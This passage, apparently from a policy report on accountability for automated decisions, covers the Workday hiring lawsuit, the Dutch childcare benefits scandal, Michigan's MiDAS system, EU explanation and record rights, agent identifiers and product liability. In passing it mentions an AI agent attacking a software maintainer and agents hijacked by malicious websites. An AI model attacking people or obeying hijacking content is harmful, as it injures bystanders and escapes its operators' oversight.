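Lin asked for another look at whether Workday might at least possess the data, since it is stored on Workday's servers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the answer in July was no, because the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from accessing freely.

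Workday says the data belongs to its customers, and the applicants can still ask those employers for it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that they may have to produce the data in response to a subpoena. But according to Maatman and colleagues, some of the organisations that received subpoenas said that the applicants should get the data from Workday.

Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company, so she accepted that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered them. The applicants argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

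A few weeks later, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". The tests may well support that claim, but the applicants cannot check. The ruling also gives other vendors a reason to have lawyers run their bias tests, which Maatman and colleagues advise companies to do.

Beeler did order Workday to give the applicants documents it had prepared for US government agencies that monitor equal employment. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these documents may show whether it knew of possible disparities. They cannot show how the tools affected applicants at thousands of other employers.

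On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them represent much larger classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruitment product in 2024, which suggests how large the classes could be.

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises. Workday opposed the new classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, and each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. It argued that a court would therefore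 have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

Workday also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people in the collective. The applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. These are serious gaps in an age discrimination case, but they do not show that the tools are fair, and they exist partly because Workday successfully resisted handing over its customers' data.

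Workday also points out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024, since Mobley's rejections point to Workday's AI only if he would have done better without it. But the comparison is crude. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so we would expect mostly rejections in both groups. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers with and without the feature.

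Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and neither Workday nor any employer has had to compensate an applicant.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. Between about 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of a childcare fee, might have to repay a whole year's benefit, which could exceed €10,000. Many fell into severe debt. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

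From 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model" to choose some of the applications its staff would check. The model learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the authority for not telling these officials why an application had scored highly.

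It is unclear how many families came under suspicion because of the model. In one well-known case from 2014, investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. The harsh repayment rule applied regardless of how a family had come to the authority's attention, so removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of families fairer but would not have prevented the scandal.

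The tax authority maintained that the law required it to reclaim the full amount. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this interpretation for years, until October 2019. Responsibility was also divided between the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was in charge of the childcare law, and the Ministry of Finance, which was in charge of the tax authority that applied it. Former ministers told a parliamentary inquiry that important warnings had not reached them.

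Parents had trouble finding out what they had supposedly done wrong. Some finally obtained their files in 2019, but officials had blacked out much of the text. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, had written a memo concluding that the authority had wronged the parents in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not receive the memo until 2020. Journalists, the parents' lawyers and a few members of parliament uncovered much of what had happened.

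The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted. It fined the Ministry of Finance €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. In both cases one part of the state was paying another. None of the money went to victims, although the government pays recognised victims at least €30,000 each under a separate scheme.

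The inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), came out in December 2020. It criticised the government, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation had limited political consequences, since an election was due in March anyway and Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and then led the next government.

A few politicians gave up their posts. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the benefits, had resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had previously held the same post, left the government in January 2021, and the former social affairs minister Lodewijk Asscher stepped down as leader of the Labour Party. Civil servants largely escaped consequences. The finance ministry had reported the tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination, but the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal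 investigation. As part of the state, the authority had the kind of immunity from criminal law that Bovens described. No outside software supplier was held accountable for the risk model.

### Michigan's MiDAS fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Fast Enterprises supplied the main software, SAS Institute supplied the fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped the agency manage the project.

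MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods was to spread someone's earnings for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. This method would assign her about $460 a week, even for the weeks when she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden income.

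The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Anyone who failed to reply within about ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any employee having looked at the case. The notices did not properly explain what the person had done wrong. The agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

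The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued it in federal court. An initial review covered 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement, and found that 93% of them were wrong. People often quote this figure as the system's error rate, but a fuller review in 2017 produced a somewhat lower one:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share overturned | Approximate number overturned |
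|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

The agency repaid about $21 million, and the state moved the agency's director to another job. Claimants also wanted compensation for the harm the accusations had done. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, which began in 2015, the state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages from it for violating their constitutional rights. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, by four votes to three. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

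Other claimants sued the three companies and several agency officials in federal court, in Cahoo v. SAS. The companies blamed the agency, which had decided how the system should work. In 2019 an appeals court allowed claims to continue against officials for denying people due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. But the lawsuit never produced a judgment holding any of the companies liable. As in the Dutch scandal, taxpayers bore most of the cost.

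### What made tracing succeed or fail

Parents in the Netherlands and claimants in Michigan knew who had accused them, because in each case the agency that used the software also made the decision and demanded the money. Michigan used contractors, but people could still sue the state. The employers Mobley applied to made their decisions separately, and nobody outside those companies could see how much Workday's scores had influenced those decisions.

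Michigan's staff could also check each accusation of fraud by reopening the file and looking for evidence that the person had lied, which is how the agency discovered its error rate. A single job rejection can't be checked this way, because an employer may lawfully turn down a good candidate. Mobley needs to compare groups of applicants instead, and the records he needs are spread across hundreds of employers.

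Access to records depended on who was asking. The Dutch parliament could question ministers, and the data protection authority could investigate the tax authority without waiting for a parent to prove a case. In Michigan, a settlement of the first federal lawsuit required the agency to review its past findings. The applicants suing Workday must rely on court procedure, and so far contracts and legal privilege have kept important evidence from them. Disclosure duties like those in EU law could help applicants get such evidence.

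The software's complexity was not the main obstacle in any of the three cases. Spreading wages over a quarter is simple arithmetic. The Dutch model was harder to understand, but the data protection authority could establish that nationality was an input without explaining every score. Even in the Workday case, the main disputes have been about who made the decisions and who must provide the data. Understanding the model may become more important if the applicants ever get to test it.

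Both governments paid, but only after years, and the people who had designed or supplied the systems bore little of the responsibility. A judgment against Workday would therefore go further than either benefits case in holding a supplier responsible. There may also be many violations that nobody has tried to trace. Reuters notes that few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring tools, even though surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use them.

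## What records and explanations can an affected person obtain?

The applicants suing Workday have had to ask a court for much of their evidence. EU law gives people some rights to information before they sue. Suppose a bank in the EU refuses a woman a €5,000 loan. The bank assessed her with an outside vendor's scoring software, which used a rating from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's finances. To find out what went wrong, she has to learn that the bank used AI, get an explanation, identify the other companies and perhaps persuade a regulator to examine the software.

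Software that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. It also profiles people, so its provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). We assume that the Act's high-risk duties, which start in December 2027, already apply and that the bank's system is new. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, these duties do not apply to a private lender's older system unless its design changes significantly after they start.

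### Learning that AI was used

The bank has to tell her that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about her. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires this of all organisations that use Annex III systems in this way. The wording sets no deadline and does not require the bank to name the software or its maker.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, separately requires companies to disclose significant decisions made solely by automated means. A new Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to tell rejected applicants if it used automated processing to assess them. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

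Annex III of the AI Act excludes software that detects financial fraud, so if a fraud filter blocked her application, the Act would not require the bank to tell her.

Companies also break these rules. An Austrian energy supplier automatically rejected a customer because of an automated rating by the credit bureau KSV1870, and neither company informed him, according to noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him. In another Austrian case, a credit agency denied making automated decisions, but a court disagreed because other companies relied heavily on the agency's scores when deciding whether to offer contracts (PPC Land, *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*).

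### Getting an explanation

Three EU laws could entitle her to an explanation:

| Law | Who must explain | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the personal data | It made a significant decision solely by automated means |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Its credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | It based a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of an Annex III system |

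If a loan officer really made the decision, the GDPR right may not apply to the bank. It may still apply to the credit bureau, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

The other two rights can apply even when a person makes the decision. Under the credit directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, the lender must give the applicant a clear and comprehensible explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her own view and ask for a review.

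Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that this right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It may therefore add little for a loan applicant, but it matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a score.

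The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

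An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. The woman then went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
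- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The company could not avoid explaining just because the calculation was complicated. If the Austrian court confirmed that the real result differed from the one the company had given her, the company also had to explain why.

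The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the loan applicant how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Suppose the bank in our example requires 600 points and she has 570. The software deducted 40 points because she had recently moved and 35 because of her postcode. An extra €300 of monthly income would have added 30. Removing either deduction or adding that income would have got her the loan, with 610, 605 or 600 points.

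If the bank mentions only income, its explanation is accurate but misleading. She would not learn that her postcode mattered, although it could be a proxy for ethnic origin. The court's test requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, so this explanation should fail, but she cannot easily tell that something is missing.

She also cannot use this right to get the other applicants' results that would reveal discrimination against a group, because those are their personal data.

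### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets prevented it from revealing more. Austrian law supported it, generally denying access to personal data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

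This takes the final decision away from the company, which is a considerable improvement for applicants. The company can still raise the objection, and the applicant then has to wait for a ruling. She may receive only part of the information, but an official will at least have seen the rest and can compare the explanation with the real calculation.

National courts are still deciding what explanations must include. A court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%. In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data, even if the bureau chose them because of someone's age and place of residence. The court did not decide whether the bureau must disclose those statistics as part of the "logic involved". PPC Land's *Statistical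 credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports both cases.

### Finding the provider

The AI Act creates a public EU database of high-risk systems. Before selling its software, the vendor must register its name and the product, along with the product's purpose and a short description of its inputs and logic (Article 49). Private deployers do not have to register, so the loan applicant could find a list of credit-scoring products without learning which one her bank uses. If a benefits agency had rejected her, she could look up the agency's entry, because public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go in a section that the public cannot see.

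The European Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty for providers that rely on the exemption in Article 6(3). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision to keep the duty but objected that the final agreement had weakened it. The European Union's amendments removed the summary of why the provider considers its system exempt and the list of countries where the system is available from the registration entry. The public can still see which of the four grounds for exemption the provider relied on, but not the provider's reasoning.

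The GDPR may be more useful for finding the vendor. The applicant can ask the bank who received her personal data and where it got any data she did not supply. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that companies must normally name the actual recipients, not just the kind of organisation. The bank should therefore name the vendor if the vendor processed her application on its own servers, but it need not if the software ran entirely on the bank's computers, because the vendor then never received her data.

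Some companies allegedly give incomplete answers. noyb's *C064 CRIF GmbH (Austria)* accuses another credit bureau of never revealing its sources and of naming only the recipients from the previous six months. The complaint was still pending after a year and a half.

Even when she knows the vendor's name, the AI Act gives her a right to an explanation only from the deployer, here the bank, which may not know enough to give a good one. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine hiring tools built on other companies' general-purpose models. They found that a tool's provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. This makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the tool, which ultimately affects applicants. A lender that buys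 its scoring software could have the same problem.

### Records for the authorities

The AI Act also requires companies to keep records that she has no right to see under the Act. The main duties, in the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke publishes, are as follows:

| Record | Who holds it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | The provider, for 10 years | Authorities and any outside body that certifies the system |
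| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls, usually for at least six months | Authorities |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The deployer, which sends the results to the authority | Authorities; the public sees a summary if the deployer is a public body |
| Serious incident report (Article 73) | The provider and the authority that receives it | Authorities, including rights bodies if the incident concerns fundamental rights |

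The technical documentation describes how the system works, what data the provider used and how the system performed in tests, including any potentially discriminatory effects. This would make it harder for a provider to keep all its bias testing confidential, as Workday has done. Member states must also make sure authorities can still access the documents if the provider goes bankrupt. The July 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form for the documentation.

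The logs could be the best evidence of what happened to a particular application, but the Act sets a minimum list of what they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A credit-scoring log has to help people monitor the system and spot risks, but it might not record the cut-off the bank used.

The six-month minimum for which most companies must keep logs is also short, since a victim may take longer than that to suspect discrimination. Banks instead keep their logs for as long as financial-services law requires. The applicant can request a copy of the entries about her under the GDPR while they still exist, because they are personal data.

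Before using the software, the bank must assess its risks to fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. This duty mostly applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes that it also covers banks that check creditworthiness. Since July 2026, deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This avoids duplicate work, but a privacy assessment may cover discrimination only briefly.

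A deployer that identifies a serious incident, such as a breach of EU anti-discrimination law, must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The provider must report it within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for some of the most serious incidents. The authority then informs the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but nobody is required to tell the applicant.

This works well for an obvious failure, such as software that suddenly rejects everyone from one country, but less well for a modest disparity that appears only across thousands of decisions. A company that never compares those decisions won't know there is a disparity to report.

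### Getting a regulator to look inside

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who has reason to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, "any natural or legal person" can complain, so a consumer group could too. For a bank, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The authority can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks have proved insufficient.

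The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to a decision on her complaint. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority has to handle her complaint, and she can go to court if she hears nothing about its progress or outcome within three months.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that consumers first ask for an explanation and then complain if it suggests a violation. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wants explanations to help people recognise problems such as biased data or ineffective human oversight. That would make complaints much better informed, but Article 86 may not require such detailed explanations. It mentions only the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, and a bank could truthfully explain both without revealing that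 nobody had tested the software properly.

The applicant can also go to her country's equality body if she suspects discrimination. Article 77 of the AI Act gives these bodies access to the records that companies must keep. Originally, they could request documents directly from companies. Under the European Union's amendments, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary and hand them over "without undue delay".

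This gives equality bodies a single place to request documents but makes them depend on another authority. While the amendments were still a proposal, IHREC, Ireland's human rights and equality body, called for changes so that it could obtain, understand and use the documents promptly. The final law requires accessible language and a machine-readable format but sets no fixed deadline.

An equality body can also ask the authority to organise tests, for example with matched pairs of applications, if the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred. An applicant cannot run such tests herself, because she has no access to the software and the bank would be unlikely to let her submit hundreds of fictitious applications.

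### How far can she get alone?

She can request her data and an explanation without a lawyer, normally for free. The bank has a month to answer a GDPR request, or up to three months if the request is complex. This may be enough for a simple mistake, such as someone else's debt on her file, because she can have the error corrected and ask the bank to reconsider.

An affected person needs an authority or a court if the company refuses to answer, claims a trade secret or gives an explanation she does not believe. She also needs one to investigate discrimination against a group. A court can order a company to disclose evidence in some claims, including those under the EU's new product liability rules, but she has to bring a case first.

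The Austrian cases show how long this can take. The woman who wanted a €10 phone contract won in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what she should receive. In the energy customer's case, the data protection authority found the rating unlawful about a year after noyb complained on his behalf, and ordered the companies to explain their decisions. It also banned KSV1870 from automatically rating him again without his consent. The decision was not final, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

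The EU may also weaken the GDPR rights. EDRi (2026) warned in March that a proposed amendment would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive. Companies do receive some requests meant only to pressure them, but a bank could mistake a request from an applicant preparing a complaint for one of these. In July the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

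### Tracing an AI agent

All these rights help only an applicant who knows whom to ask. Suppose the bank rejected her because an AI agent had already applied for six loans in her name. The bank can show her the applications, but it may not know who was running the agent. The software maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked also did not know who was running it.

Alan Chan and colleagues discussed agent identifiers and activity logs as possible solutions in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier is a label an agent presents to the websites and services it uses. It might show only that the visitor is an AI agent, or also identify the person or company responsible for the agent.

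One version would work like a car's number plate. The company hosting the agent checks its customer's identity and issues an identifier, digitally signed to make it hard to forge. The bank stores the identifier with each loan application. If an application turns out to be fraudulent, a court can order the host to reveal which customer was using the agent.

The identifier leads to an operator but does not show what the operator did. An activity log could record the operator's instructions and each step the agent took. The log might show that the operator asked for fraudulent loans, or that a malicious website had hijacked the agent. The AI Act requires logs only from high-risk systems, and a general-purpose personal assistant usually isn't one.

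Criminals could avoid such a scheme by running a freely available model on their own computers, without an identifier or logs. Banks could refuse agents that do not identify themselves, but an agent that controls an ordinary web browser can pass as a person. Identifiers would therefore work best against careless operators and those who use large commercial services.

The main objection is privacy. People may ask an agent about an illness, a divorce or a new job, and a complete log would record all of it. If the agent always used the same identifier, companies could combine their records and follow its owner from one website to another. A government could demand the records to find a journalist's source.

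An agent could instead use a different identifier for each service, with only the host able to connect them. The log could record actions, such as submitting a loan application, without the private conversation that led to them. But that conversation may be the only evidence of what the operator wanted, and the host can still leak or misuse the information. The case for identifiers is therefore much stronger for agents that borrow money or sign contracts than for agents that only look things up.

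## Which companies does the law make answerable?

Identifying the companies behind a refused loan does little for the applicant unless a law makes at least one of them responsible. In the EU, the AI Act sets out which company must prevent the harm, while other laws determine which company must pay compensation for it. A vendor can therefore be fined heavily for a faulty system without having to compensate the people harmed.

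### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. In the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke publishes, the provider of a high-risk system must make it meet the Act's technical requirements, complete a formal assessment before selling it, and put its own name and address on the system or its documents. If the system turns out not to comply, the provider must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. The provider must also record which managers and staff are responsible for what. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because an authority could use the record to find out who was in charge of testing for bias.

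The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

In the loan example, the vendor answers for a model that wrongly deducts points for certain postcodes, and the bank answers for feeding it unsuitable data. Responsibility for the 600-point cut-off is harder to assign, because if the vendor's instructions recommend it, the bank can say that it followed them.

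These roles can change. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may divide the duties differently;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards;
- it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

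An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could fall under the last of these. The employer would then have to document, test and assess the system as if it had built it.

The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Union's July 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily include such a ban in its terms of use. An employer that ignores the ban then has all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to fulfil them. This gives employers a good reason to follow the terms, but it does not help an applicant whom an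 employer has already rejected after ignoring them.

The amendments also introduced fines for companies that refuse to give this help or fail to make the required written agreements with their suppliers. This gives small vendors some leverage against the take-it-or-leave-it contracts that Cobbe and colleagues described. But the fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include every supplier. A company that sells a general-purpose model is a provider, but one that sells a tool for cleaning data may be neither a provider nor an operator.

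A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there. The representative keeps the key documents for ten years, and authorities can deal with it instead of the provider. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it has to resign and tell the authorities why. Its resignation gives the authorities an early warning, but may also leave them without a contact in the EU when they need one.

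Most of these duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits agency may face no fine.

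Fines under the Act go to the state. The Act lets affected people complain and ask for an explanation, but gives them no right to compensation. But an authority setting a fine must consider what the company did to reduce the harm, which gives the company a reason to compensate victims voluntarily. Victims can also use a breach of the Act as evidence in a claim under another law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

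For physical injuries, the most important of these other laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

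The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes it, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. According to its recitals, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as the system's manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

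The directive contains a list of possible defendants, designed so that an injured person can usually find one in the EU:

| Who can be liable | When |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Always, if the product is defective |
| The manufacturer of a component | If its defective component made the product defective |
| The importer and the authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
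| A fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods for others | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative in it |
| A distributor | If nobody above can be identified in the EU and it does not name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

An online marketplace can be liable in the same way as a distributor if customers would reasonably think it was the seller. A company that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

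A company that merely uses a product is not on the list. A hospital that relies on defective diagnostic software is therefore liable only under other rules, which often require proof that it was careless.

### An injury claim, step by step

Suppose a Belgian man with diabetes buys an insulin pump in 2028. Its software predicts his blood sugar and sets the dose. An American company makes the pump, a Canadian company supplied the prediction model, and a Dutch company imported the device. One night the pump gives him far too much insulin. He has a seizure, falls and breaks his hip. Treatment and lost earnings cost him €60,000. We assume Belgium has put the directive into national law.

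He must first show that he suffered damage that the directive covers. Physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm qualify. So does damage to property or data, unless he used the property only for work or used the data for work at all. He can claim his full €60,000, and national law determines whether he is also compensated for pain. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the directive abolishes the old caps on compensation for injuries and the €500 threshold for property damage.

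The claimant then chooses whom to sue. The importer is the easiest to reach, and it is liable even though it never saw the code. The pump's maker and the model's supplier can also be liable.

Next he needs evidence. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as hospital records and readings from his glucose monitor, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an understandable form, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. But the order covers only evidence that defendant has, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by anyone else. If he sues only the importer, it may truthfully reply that the software's records are in America. The applicants suing Workday had a similar problem. He would do better to sue the American company as well, to get its evidence, and keep the importer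 as a defendant in case he cannot collect the money from abroad.

He may not have to prove the defect fully. The court must presume that the pump was defective if any of these is true:

- the defendant did not disclose evidence that it had to disclose;
- the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, which includes lacking a legally required means of logging its operation;
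- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. For example, a seizure is a typical result of an insulin overdose.

If the technology is so complex that a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving his case after the disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the model miscalculated the dose. In a country whose courts normally require near certainty, the claimant would usually lose. Under the directive, the court can presume the defect, and the company has to rebut it. The claimant does not need to explain how the model works to show that proving his case is too difficult.

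The American company could argue that the pump was safe when he bought it and that a later update made it dangerous. This defence fails if the company controlled the update. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Most countries accept this "development risk" defence, but some do not.

If he wins, each liable company owes him the whole €60,000. He can collect it all from the importer, which can then try to recover the money from the others. A nurse's mistake would not reduce his award, but his own carelessness might. Contracts between the companies do not affect what he receives. He must sue within three years of when he knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable, and normally within ten years of when the pump went on the market.

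### What the directive leaves out

None of this helps the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because under the directive's recitals, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses should not by themselves trigger liability. If the refusal made her clinically depressed, she could argue that she had suffered a recognised psychological injury. But she would also have to show that the scoring software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might well decide that an unfair score is not a safety fault.

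Even people with physical injuries may have different rights depending on where they live. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the firm knew of. In a country that misses the deadline, a person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there must keep applying the old national rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as they can.

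The directive is meant to create the same rules everywhere, but the drafts differ. Finland and Sweden left out the word "excessive", so claimants there might need to show only that proof is difficult. Finland also rejects the development risk defence. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden believes the presumptions in effect reverse the burden of proof, which the EU's lawmakers apparently did not intend. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that claimants may sue wherever the rules suit them best, and reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance. The differences may last until the Court of Justice rules on them.

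### Data protection and equality law

The loan applicant's closest equivalent to the pump user's claim is a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation to compensation, including for distress. The Product Liability Directive expressly preserves this right.

Suppose the bank's software automatically refused her in breach of the GDPR, and she had to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of €400. She can claim the €400 from the bank. If the credit bureau was also responsible, she can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

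A claimant still has to prove a breach, some damage and a causal link between them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, although the damage need not be serious. Awards for distress can be tiny. In a case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for merely losing control of one's data.

Article 82 also applies to the software's developer only in some cases. If the developer processes her application on its own servers for the bank, it is probably a processor, and it is liable only if it breached duties specific to processors or departed from the bank's lawful instructions. If the software runs entirely on the bank's computers, the developer does not process her data and Article 82 does not apply to it, even if its model caused the problem.

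Equality law deals with discrimination more directly. EU rules cover race and sex both at work and in services such as loans. They cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work, so if a bank refuses someone a loan because of her age, she has to rely on national law. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none.

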